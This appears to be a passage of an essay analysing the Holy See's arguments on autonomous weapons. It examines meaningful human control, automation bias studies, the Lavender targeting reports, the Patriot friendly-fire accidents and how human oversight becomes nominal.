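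This can look like a concession, because governments could promise to define who is responsible at every stage and then say that this answers the objection to autonomous weapons. Marcus Schulzke defends a similar view in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), arguing that military and civilian leaders share the blame for what autonomous weapons do because they set the conditions in which the weapons act.

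Parliaments could make a commander legally liable for whatever an autonomous weapon does, just as many countries make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it causes, even if the owner was careful. But Sparrow asked who could fairly be blamed. A law cannot make blame fair, and it might place the blame on an operator who could not have controlled the outcome.

A chain of responsibility may also be complete on paper even though nobody in it decided to kill the victim. Suppose an autonomous drone searching a valley kills a shepherd. The designers may answer for poor training data, the procurement office for skipping a test, and the officer for choosing a valley where people lived. Each of them answers for creating a risk, but none of them decided that this man should die. A strike by a piloted aircraft involves just as many people, but one of them makes that decision.

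Leo demands the chain in addition to a human decision, so the chain covers everyone whose work surrounds a decision that a person still makes. It would apply equally to software that only recommends targets, where a person formally decides but may depend heavily on the designers' work.

However, by demanding that governments allocate responsibility for military AI, Leo implicitly concedes that they can. A state with strict liability, good records and generous compensation would have met much of Sparrow's objection, but there would still be no person who decided about the shepherd. That complaint rests on the arguments from judgment and dignity. The responsibility argument gives a strong reason to prohibit weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. It does not by itself support a permanent ban on predictable, tightly limited weapons, since whoever launches one knows well enough what it will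 do.

### Whether distance makes war easier to start

The Holy See also argues from consequences, and evidence can support or weaken that argument. In the passage of the encyclical that CCJR reproduces, Leo repeated the Vatican's earlier warning that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". According to Crux, Pacho had said in February that they also remove the burden of responsibility, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict". In the position paper, which Payne quotes, the Holy See said that outsourcing lethal decisions separates those who make them from the "human cost of conflicts".

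These statements make claims about both governments and soldiers. Governments may start wars more readily if their own troops are not at risk. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to test American opinion and found people somewhat more willing to support a drone attack than one that would send in ground troops. This supports the Holy See's case, although answering a survey is very different from deciding in cabinet to go to war.

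Unmanned weapons may also make a crisis easier to contain. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg describes games in which security professionals sent drones on risky missions more readily than crewed aircraft, but retaliated less when the other side shot a drone down. Similarly, after Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This evidence suggests that governments will use unmanned weapons more often, but it does not show that large wars become more likely.

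None of this evidence is about autonomy. Remotely piloted drones keep soldiers out of danger as well as autonomous ones do. NPR reported in November 2026 that the UN attributed 80 per cent of that year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, which people still controlled from a distance. A treaty that required a human decision before every attack would do almost nothing to stop drones from making war easier. Autonomy might make the problem worse, because a government that didn't need trained pilots could launch far more drones at once.

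The claim about soldiers goes back to Francis, who said that remote control lessened people's perception of the devastation and made their approach to war "even more cold and detached". Drone crews are a poor example of this. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of US Air Force pilots and found that, after adjustment for other differences, drone pilots had mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft. A drone crew may watch a man for days before killing him, and then watch what the missile has done. If the camera keeps crews aware of the harm they do, the study weakens Francis's point about remote control but strengthens the case against autonomous weapons, which can kill with nobody watching.

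### Whether opposing algorithms could escalate a war

Opposing algorithms could cause the escalation that the Holy See fears. For example, one navy's unmanned boats might classify a sudden turn by the other side's boats as an attack and open fire. The other boats might return fire, and both fleets might call in more weapons before any officer understood what had happened.

No war is known to have started like this, so the evidence comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive the main American share index down by about nine per cent before prices largely recovered the same afternoon. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, calls the military equivalent a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). He notes that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, whereas enemies have no outside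 authority to stop both sides.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. A single game with human players can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

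Human delay has prevented at least one possible disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had misled the satellites. His case supports the Holy See's demand that people have time to question a machine, though people have also misread signals and escalated crises when no software was involved.

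The escalation argument is more plausible as an objection to autonomy specifically than the argument about distance, because the danger comes from removing the human pause. But it does not match the prohibition the Holy See has proposed. Two fleets of unmanned boats shooting at each other would target no people and might cause no accidental casualties, at least at first, but could still draw their governments into a war.

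## What human control means in the Holy See's texts

The Holy See also demands that decisions about life and death stay under human control, and it relies on this demand for weapons and targeting software that its proposed prohibition does not cover. It took much of its vocabulary for human control from other participants in the talks, and the adjectives it used to describe that control changed several times between 2021 and 2026. The position paper also describes what a person in control must know and be able to do.

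### The origin of "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a small British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013 with a paper on British government policy. Ministers had said that the country's weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this commitment meant little until they explained what they meant by control, since anyone who switches a weapon on controls it in some sense. The group asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

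Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, and Heather Roff, an American researcher, later explained the reasoning in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They wrote that almost everyone objects to a machine using force with no human control, and that few people would say a man is in control if he presses a button whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding what is happening. They wanted the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case as well as the first, so the phrase was meant to rule out nominal control long before the Holy See wrote about it.

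Delegations took up the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first meeting of experts in May 2014, and many have used it since. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that its vagueness helped make it popular. States that wanted a ban and states that wanted to keep most of their weapons could both support it, and a definition would have divided them. A navy would lack control whenever a gun like the Phalanx was in automatic mode if control meant approving each shot, while the campaigners would have gained nothing if it meant only switching the weapon on.

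Governments are closer to agreeing on particular elements of human control than on the concept as a whole. *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), a study by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, compares their statements and identifies common ground, including on limits to how long and over what area a weapon may operate. States that accept such limits can still disagree about what a person has to do once the weapon is active.

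### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American formula is slightly older. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase.

American officials have defended "judgment" as the better word. In a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, the United States told the expert group that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, because he approved its recommendations by reflex. Roff and Moyes made much the same complaint about the man with the button, but the Americans drew a different conclusion from it. If judgment is what matters, a commander can exercise it in advance, by deciding to send a weapon that will find its own targets later.

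The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and circumstances. It says the Pentagon's directive requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require a person to operate it by hand. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, and the armed forces must test the weapons and train their operators.

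A flexible standard has some merit. Nobody could write down in advance how carefully a driver must behave on every street, so lawyers use words such as "reasonable" and courts decide what counts. But the Pentagon itself decides what counts as appropriate judgment in its own weapons. The phrase sets no minimum, so in principle the appropriate level for a fast enough battle could be a single decision made hours earlier.

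The United States does sometimes use the word "control." In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American delegation spoke of human control over autonomous weapons at the end of the 2026 conference. The expert group's September text uses both "judgment" and "control," so it includes each side's preferred word.

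The Holy See also talks about judgment, more often than most delegations do. It means moral judgment, which includes recognising the person on the other side as a person, whereas the Pentagon wants a competent decision about the use of a weapon. A commander who launches a well-tested weapon into a valley without knowing who is there might meet the Pentagon's standard but could hardly meet the Holy See's.

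### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, made the best-known attempt to turn "meaningful human control" into a theory. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) builds on an older account of when people are responsible for what they do. On that account, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons, meaning they would have acted differently if they had had a good enough reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to systems made up of people and machines, and propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

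The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy tankers carrying fuel to an enemy brigade. The army's commander wants to stop the fuel without killing civilians. One tanker leaves the road and parks beside a hospital. The drone is tracking the commander's reasons if it now holds off, but not if it attacks because the tanker still matches its target profile. Giving a supervisor a stop button doesn't change this if there is no time to press it.

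The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it is likely to have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. Suppose the drone cannot tell a fuel tanker from a milk lorry. If the officer who launches it knows this, the death of a milk lorry driver can be traced to her. But if she had one day's training and assumed that the engineers had solved the problem, while the engineers assumed that trained officers would catch such mistakes, tracing fails because nobody had the necessary understanding, even though every name is on the right form.

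The theory explains well why a person's place in the loop is such poor evidence of control. An officer who approves attacks without understanding the software may do nothing to meet either condition. But neither condition requires anyone to decide about a particular tanker and its driver. If the drone responded reliably to the commander's reasons, and the commander understood the drone, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that she had meaningful control even though the drone chose the tanker. They regard this as a strength because it allows autonomy and human control to increase together.

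The Holy See could accept tracing, which resembles its own demand that somebody answer for a killing. It could also welcome tracking as an engineering standard, because a drone that spares the hospital is better than one that does not. But it could not accept the two together as enough, because a machine would still have to work out what the commander's reasons require in a case she never considered, which the Holy See considers a task for prudence. Defenders of the theory can reply that the reasons remain hers and the machine only follows them. This is plausible where her reasons clearly settle the case, as with the hospital, but less plausible where two of them conflict, as when the tanker can be hit only while it passes a bus, because somebody then has to decide which reason matters more.

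### The Holy See's successive wordings

In 2018 Archbishop Jurkovic spoke in Geneva of the need to keep "the human person at the heart of decisions exerting injurious or lethal force", as The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* quotes him. By 2021 the Holy See had adopted the language of the talks. It called "meaningful human control over weapon systems" critical that year, National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reports. It also asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent" human oversight, and Francis used the same three adjectives in his peace message of 1 January 2024.

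The Holy See calls for human oversight that is "adequate", "meaningful" and "consistent". "Adequate" means enough, but does not specify how much. "Meaningful" comes from the existing debate, which includes the objection that a person who merely presses a button does not exercise meaningful control. "Consistent" could mean that oversight must continue throughout an operation or that the same standard must apply in every operation. On the first meaning, a commander who launched a weapon and had no further involvement would not be exercising consistent oversight.

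In the English text of his speech to the G7 in June 2024, Francis called for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs", and the Holy See quoted the phrase to the expert group two months later. "Proper" looks like a new and weaker term. It means only that control should be of the right kind, and it is closer to the American "appropriate" than to any term the Holy See had used before.

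But Francis spoke in Italian, and in the passage about weapons he called for a "sempre maggiore e significativo controllo umano", an ever greater and more meaningful human control. *Controllo umano significativo* is the usual Italian for "meaningful human control", the standard phrase of the Geneva talks, so the news agency ANSA translated him more exactly than the official English did. The Vatican's translator, perhaps without knowing that the phrase was standard, replaced "meaningful" with "proper". The different wording is therefore not evidence of a change in policy, though a delegate who had only the English could easily have read it that way.

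In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV replaced "meaningful" with a requirement that control be "effective, self-aware and responsible", as Human Rights Watch quotes him. These adjectives describe the person who exercises control and whether that person can change what happens, while the earlier ones mostly described how much oversight there should be.

The word "effective" does the most to rule out control in name only. An officer's control is not effective if her refusal would come too late to stop the missile, or if her superiors would routinely overrule it. "Responsible" can mean that she takes care or that she must answer for the result. Leo probably meant both, since he also asked for a clear chain of responsibility.

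Calling an officer "self-aware" presumably means that she should be conscious of making a decision about a human life, rather than clearing an item from a queue. The word is an odd choice, because in English it usually describes people who know their own faults or fictional computers that become conscious. But it fits the Vatican's view that only a self-aware being can listen to its conscience. The requirement would be hard to put in a treaty, because an inspector can check what an officer saw on her screen but not whether she was aware of what it meant.

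On 30 October 2026, Leo called for "effective, informed, and responsible" oversight. If the change from "self-aware" to "informed" was deliberate, it made the standard easier to apply, because an army can show what information an officer had. But the change may again be due to translation. Vatican News in Spanish describes the control demanded in the position paper as *consciente*, where the English has "self-aware". Both *consciente* and the Italian *consapevole* can describe someone who knows what he is doing, and "informed" is a reasonable translation of either in some contexts. Payne reports that the Holy See returned to the encyclical's wording in the position paper three weeks later, so "informed" did not replace "self-aware".

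In the spring of 2026, before the encyclical came out, Monsignor Robert Murphy of the Holy See's New York mission told a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that AI leaves less time for deliberation and can hide the basis of an assessment. He said these effects together undermine "the conditions necessary for clear and accountable human judgement", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat warns against AI in nuclear weapons systems* (2026). He was talking about decisions that could kill millions, but an officer approving a strike on one house also needs time and an explanation of the assessment.

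Leo's formula resembles one proposed by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who have both worked on Pentagon policy, though this does not show that anyone in the Vatican had read them. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) proposed that operators should make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons" and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully. It also called for testing and training good enough to make control effective. But the standard concerned decisions to use a weapon, and Horowitz and Scharre meant it to cover ordinary homing missiles, whose users sometimes do not know exactly what they will hit. It therefore allows looser control than the popes have in mind, even though its adjectives are very similar to Leo's.

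The USCCB's summary of Leo's sentence tells American Catholics that lethal force may not pass to "automated processes" and must remain under "self-aware, responsible human control". It leaves out the strictest words, "opaque" and "effective". Without them, a conscientious officer might seem to meet the pope's standard by approving a target, even if he could not learn why the software chose it and his objection would have changed nothing.

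### Control, oversight and supervision

In ordinary English, "control", "supervision" and "oversight" mean different things. A driver controls a car, while an instructor in the passenger seat supervises the driver and may have a second brake. The authority that licenses driving schools has oversight of both, but it is not in the car and may only hear of an accident a month later. If the Holy See meant these differences, its move from "control" to "oversight" in October 2026 would be a retreat.

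The Holy See usually seems to treat "control", "supervision" and "oversight" as synonyms. In August 2021, it warned the expert group about weapons without "any direct human supervision" (quoted by Ecumenical News) and also asked for meaningful human control. In the autumn of 2024, it referred to the same recommendation by Guterres in two statements at the UN. One supported a ban on weapons that function without "human control or oversight", and the other worded this as "human control or supervision".

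Translation encourages vagueness about "human control". The Italian *controllo* can mean command of a machine or a check, such as the one at a passport desk. An Italian speaker can therefore ask for *controllo umano* over a weapon without specifying whether the person steers it or inspects what it does.

Even a single speech can cause confusion by using one word in two senses. According to El Diario de Sonora, Leo said in October 2026 that decisions about life and force need human *supervisión*, and that the most urgent task included setting up independent *supervisión* of AI. The first use refers to a person who can stop an attack, while the second refers to an institution that monitors developers and governments and will not be present when an officer has to decide whether to attack a house.

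A rule that uses "oversight", the weakest-sounding of the three words, can still be strict if it specifies what the person must be able to do. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Act does not apply to military AI.

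### The position paper's requirements

The Holy See supplied much of this detail in its position paper to the Seventh Review Conference (CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10). Catholic Culture reports that one part is titled "The imperative of effective and self-aware human agency". Vatican News summarises the requirements, which concern the person who authorises force, the equipment, the time available and the records.

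A person who authorises an attack must take into account the context, the system's limitations and the foreseeable consequences. Suppose software proposes a strike on a lorry that has stopped in a village. The context includes the market being held there that day. One limitation might be that engineers trained the system on pictures taken in summer, and it is now snowing. A foreseeable consequence is that the blast will reach the market stalls. An officer who sees only a photograph and a confidence score of 92 per cent has almost none of this information.

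The requirement therefore also applies to people far from the officer. Engineers have to find out where the system fails, and somebody has to tell her. This is very difficult if the system keeps learning after the army has accepted it, because the limits engineers found in March may be out of date by June. The Holy See's paper lists self-learning systems as a source of unpredictability, along with programming errors, biased data and cyberattacks.

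Control must also keep working when communications deteriorate. This demand is hard to meet because jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some units fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control to the end. Others use drones that can finish an attack by themselves if the link fails after the pilot has marked a target.

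The cable clearly meets the requirement, and so would a drone that returned or crashed harmlessly whenever it lost contact. A drone that searched for a new target after losing contact clearly would not. A drone that continues towards a tank its pilot has already marked is a harder case. The pilot has decided to attack that tank, much as the soldier with a Stinger has decided to attack a helicopter, but can no longer call off the attack if a bus stops next to the tank in the last ten seconds. Soldiers accept the same risk whenever they fire a shell, so the Holy See would have to either allow this drone or explain why it must meet a higher standard than artillery.

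The Holy See next said that speed must not become the supreme criterion, and that interfaces and procedures must give human authorities a real opportunity to question a recommendation and to refuse the use of force. An officer who sees only a name and an "approve" button has no basis for questioning the recommendation. If the screen also displays the evidence, its age and the reasons for doubt, she can at least ask about them. Procedures matter because an officer has little real freedom to refuse if her commander demands an explanation for each refusal but none for each approval.

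The Holy See stated that nominal supervision is not real control where the pace of operations makes human intervention impossible. This is Roff and Moyes's objection in diplomatic language. The statement also distinguishes supervision from control, terms the Holy See had long used interchangeably, by allowing that an army may have a supervisor at a desk and still lack control.

A government might object that some attacks leave no time for anyone to question anything. The Holy See does not dispute this in its statement, but it rejects describing a weapon used that way as under human control. Because it also insists that decisions about life and death remain under human control, an army would have to slow the operation down or give up the attack. The consequence is mild for a gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea, since nobody's life depends on the decision to fire at them, but it could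 be severe for a navy under attack by crewed aircraft.

The last group of requirements concerns what happens after an attack. The Holy See asked for operating logs in addition to the documented roles and system records that support accountability. A useful log would record what the software recommended and on what data, who approved it, and how long that person took. Although logs cannot give an officer control when she makes a decision, they can later provide evidence that she never had it, for instance if she approved forty attacks in 15 minutes.

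The position paper is considerably more specific about control than the Holy See's other texts. A dash in the table means that the text, as published or reported, does not address the point.

| Text | Who controls | What | When | With what information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of 2021 | Human beings | Weapon systems | "Consistent" oversight, with no stage named | – | – |
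| Francis to the G7, June 2024 | Human beings | The choices of AI programs, including in weapons | – | – | – |
| Encyclical, May 2026 | A person within a clear chain of responsibility | The decision to use lethal force | – | Enough that the process is not "opaque" | Implied by "effective" |
| Leo XIV, October 2026 | Human beings whose decisions others can examine | Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force | Always | "Informed", without details | Others can challenge the decision |
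| Position paper, November 2026 | Those who authorise the use of force | Decisions about life and death | Before force is used, and when communications degrade | The context, the system's limits and the foreseeable effects | A real opportunity to question and refuse |

The last row still leaves negotiators with choices. Vatican News mentions no minimum time for a decision and no requirement that the officer have a source of information other than the software she is supposed to question. It is also unclear whether one authorisation may cover a whole mission. For example, an officer could consider the context of a valley, the limits of a drone and the likely effects of a six-hour search, and then authorise everything the drone does there. But a drone with permission to attack for six hours makes no recommendations, so the reference to refusing a recommendation suggests that the Holy See was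 thinking of particular attacks.

It is also uncertain whether the officer must approve an attack before the weapon fires. Under one arrangement, nothing happens until she approves. Under another, the weapon shows her its target and fires after thirty seconds unless she objects. She can refuse under either, but if she is distracted or unsure, the weapon fires only under the second. The word "authorisation" suggests the first arrangement, and a treaty would need to specify that her approval is required.

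## How human control becomes nominal

An army can require an officer to approve every strike and still leave her no influence over whom it kills. This can happen without anyone planning it, through a faster program, a longer list of targets and a smaller staff, each of which looks like an improvement when the army introduces it.

### How an approval loses its effect

Suppose a captain works in a targeting cell where a decision-support system recommends people to attack. At first it gives her four names in an eight-hour shift. She spends two hours on each, reads the intercepted calls, asks an analyst about a doubtful address and rejects one of the four. Then the army connects the system to more sources of data, and it produces 240 names a shift. She now has at most two minutes for each.

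AI could plausibly produce targets much faster than a human-led process. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates this with a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. The staff may shrink at the same time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a program called the Maven Smart System to match, with twenty people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. American forces reportedly relied on Maven in 2026 to attack thousands of targets in Iran. This means that far fewer people were there to check those targets, though it does not show that anyone approved them carelessly.

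More time would not help the captain if she could not see why the program had chosen a man as a target. Her screen shows a score of 87 out of 100 for him. The score may depend on a phone he bought second-hand from a militant last month, but if the program doesn't display this, she could study the number for an hour without finding the mistake.

She also has less and less reason to look. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the captain's program is right 99 times in 100, two or three of her 240 names are wrong, but she has learned from thousands of correct ones that checking is usually a waste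 of effort. Improving the program's accuracy can therefore make her less likely to catch the errors that remain.

The operator has reason to agree with the machine even without an order from her commander, because she is much more likely to hear about a mistaken rejection than a mistaken approval. If she rejects a man who later kills a soldier, somebody will ask her why. But when she approves a strike on a man who was only a baker, the strike may destroy the evidence, and the report may list him as a militant.

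Even when the operator refuses to approve a strike, her refusal may only delay it. The rejected name can come back on the next shift with the same score, and a colleague can approve it.

One way to test an operator's control is to ask what she would have done if the program had shown her a different name. If she would have approved almost anyone, the program determined who died, and her signature only recorded it. Human Rights Watch (2026) holds the army responsible in such cases, arguing that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot cite the lack of time to excuse neglecting precautions.

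The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not oblige them to, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes out of mercy and sometimes because they could not reach them all. Shereshevsky and the Israeli lawyer Yuval Shany argue that rapid target generation erodes this restraint. Even if every name on the captain's list is a lawful target, two minutes per name gives her time to consider at most whether she may kill the man, not whether she should. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and that an army set on destruction might pursue it without such software.

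### The reporting on Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their account relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. Fortune (2024) reported that the two publications had also shared their material with the Guardian.

According to a repost of +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, those sources said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers had general permission to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or learn why the program had picked someone. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target,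 mainly to make sure the target was a man.

If that is accurate, the check was almost irrelevant to the program's likely errors. Lavender reportedly misidentified about one person in ten. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives as examples someone who shared a Hamas member's name and someone who had inherited a phone number. Either could easily be a man and so pass the check. At 20 seconds each, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the reported error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those names would be mistakes.

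The army rejected this account, saying that the computer's data were only advisory and that people made the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it also denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. So both sides agree that a person approved the targets, but they disagree about what the approval involved.

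Later reporting has weakened the most quoted claim, that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but has not disproved it. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, think the claim was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They say this in a footnote and do not examine the controversy further. Neither the magazine's sources nor the army supported their accounts with published records of review times, so the 20-second figure should count as one officer's testimony about his own practice.

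Under the alternative explanation, humans would still have little control over individual deaths. A general who tells the program to list everyone above a certain score has decided how many mistakes he will tolerate, without deciding anything about the man who inherited the phone. Whether anyone made a decision about that man depends on the later checks, which the two sides dispute.

+972 Magazine pointed out that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. Because a person formally approved the targets, rules for autonomous weapons do not cover Lavender. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same point about American policy in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not extend to software that recommends targets, and they blame the lack of scrutiny on a mistaken assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact. An army could therefore replace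 a weapon that picks its own targets with a program that picks them and an officer who approves them. This would change the legal category but might change very little for the people targeted.

### What experiments have found

The evidence on whether officers defer to machines is mixed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports the largest experiment. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

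People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more. But when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, people followed the human analyst most often.

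These rates measure influence, not bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes had no lethal consequences.

Kahn and Horowitz dealt with both problems in a later study with Laura Resnick Samotin. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they looked at whether people followed the AI when it was wrong in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to show the mistake. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences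 between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because only about half the rounds contained correct advice and the method seems to count people who kept an answer that was already right.

In the first of two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people watched eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per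 cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance.

Participants could think about the image for as long as they liked, but they could not see the symbol again. People who are unsure and have nothing to check against may follow a machine's advice even when it is based on no information. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model how armed forces identify targets, so the percentages cannot be applied to a real targeting cell.

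The experiment closest to such a cell, however, found no automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting program for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations, but it is strong evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests.

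Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because of who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

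That is reassuring about trained officers, but only if their jobs reward careful checking. An officer with hundreds of names and a commander waiting for targets may start to act like the online worker. In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Someone approving a list sees the program's answer first and may have no opinion of her own to compare it with.

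Distrusting a machine is also not the same as controlling it. An officer who rejects half the names because she dislikes computers, but cannot tell which are wrong, reduces the number of strikes without judging any of them. The crew of the *Vincennes* had real power to decide, and used it badly when they shot down the Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues mention that the ship's computer had identified the plane correctly and that the crew overrode the computer.

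### The Patriot accidents of 2003 and the operators of air defences

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq give some idea of what happens in combat, which laboratory studies cannot show. Both involved the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The system classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew believed it was coming for them. The system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones also failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile.

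Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and mechanical failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because units routinely used the automatic settings. The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The Tornado's destruction is a good example of nominal control over a weapon. People decided to fire, but the most important fact came from the machine, and they had hardly any means of checking it in a minute. Automation bias was only one cause. The crew that fired also feared for their own lives, and a working identification signal would probably have saved the jet. The case is also less relevant to target lists, because a man on a list is seldom about to kill the officer who reviews his file. If she has only a minute to review it, the army has usually chosen that limit.

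For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied well-known failures, including the loss of the Iranian airliner and Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian one in January 2020. They argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced human control over specific decisions to use force. As machines took over detecting, tracking and ranking targets, operators had less to do until the last moment, when they had to approve or stop an engagement they had done little to prepare.

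Bode also warns that these air defence systems set a precedent for what governments accept as meaningful control. The precedent involves many governments, as Bode and Watts cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defences. A government that has relied on operators with a few seconds to react can hardly say that an officer with two minutes lacks control without criticising its own practice.

Their study shows how an operator's role can shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it. It cannot show how often this leads to wrongful deaths, because it concentrates on notorious failures, and few researchers study uneventful engagements. People can also accept nominal supervision of a gun that shoots down missiles without having to accept it for a list of human targets.

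### Who takes the blame

When a system with a nominal operator kills the wrong person, the operator's name is on the record. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), by the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the likely result. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, a person can absorb the blame in much the same way, but this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers.

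One of Elish's cases is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. They made serious mistakes, which many accounts of the crash dwelt on. But designers and airlines had created a situation in which the crew rarely flew the aircraft until something went wrong.

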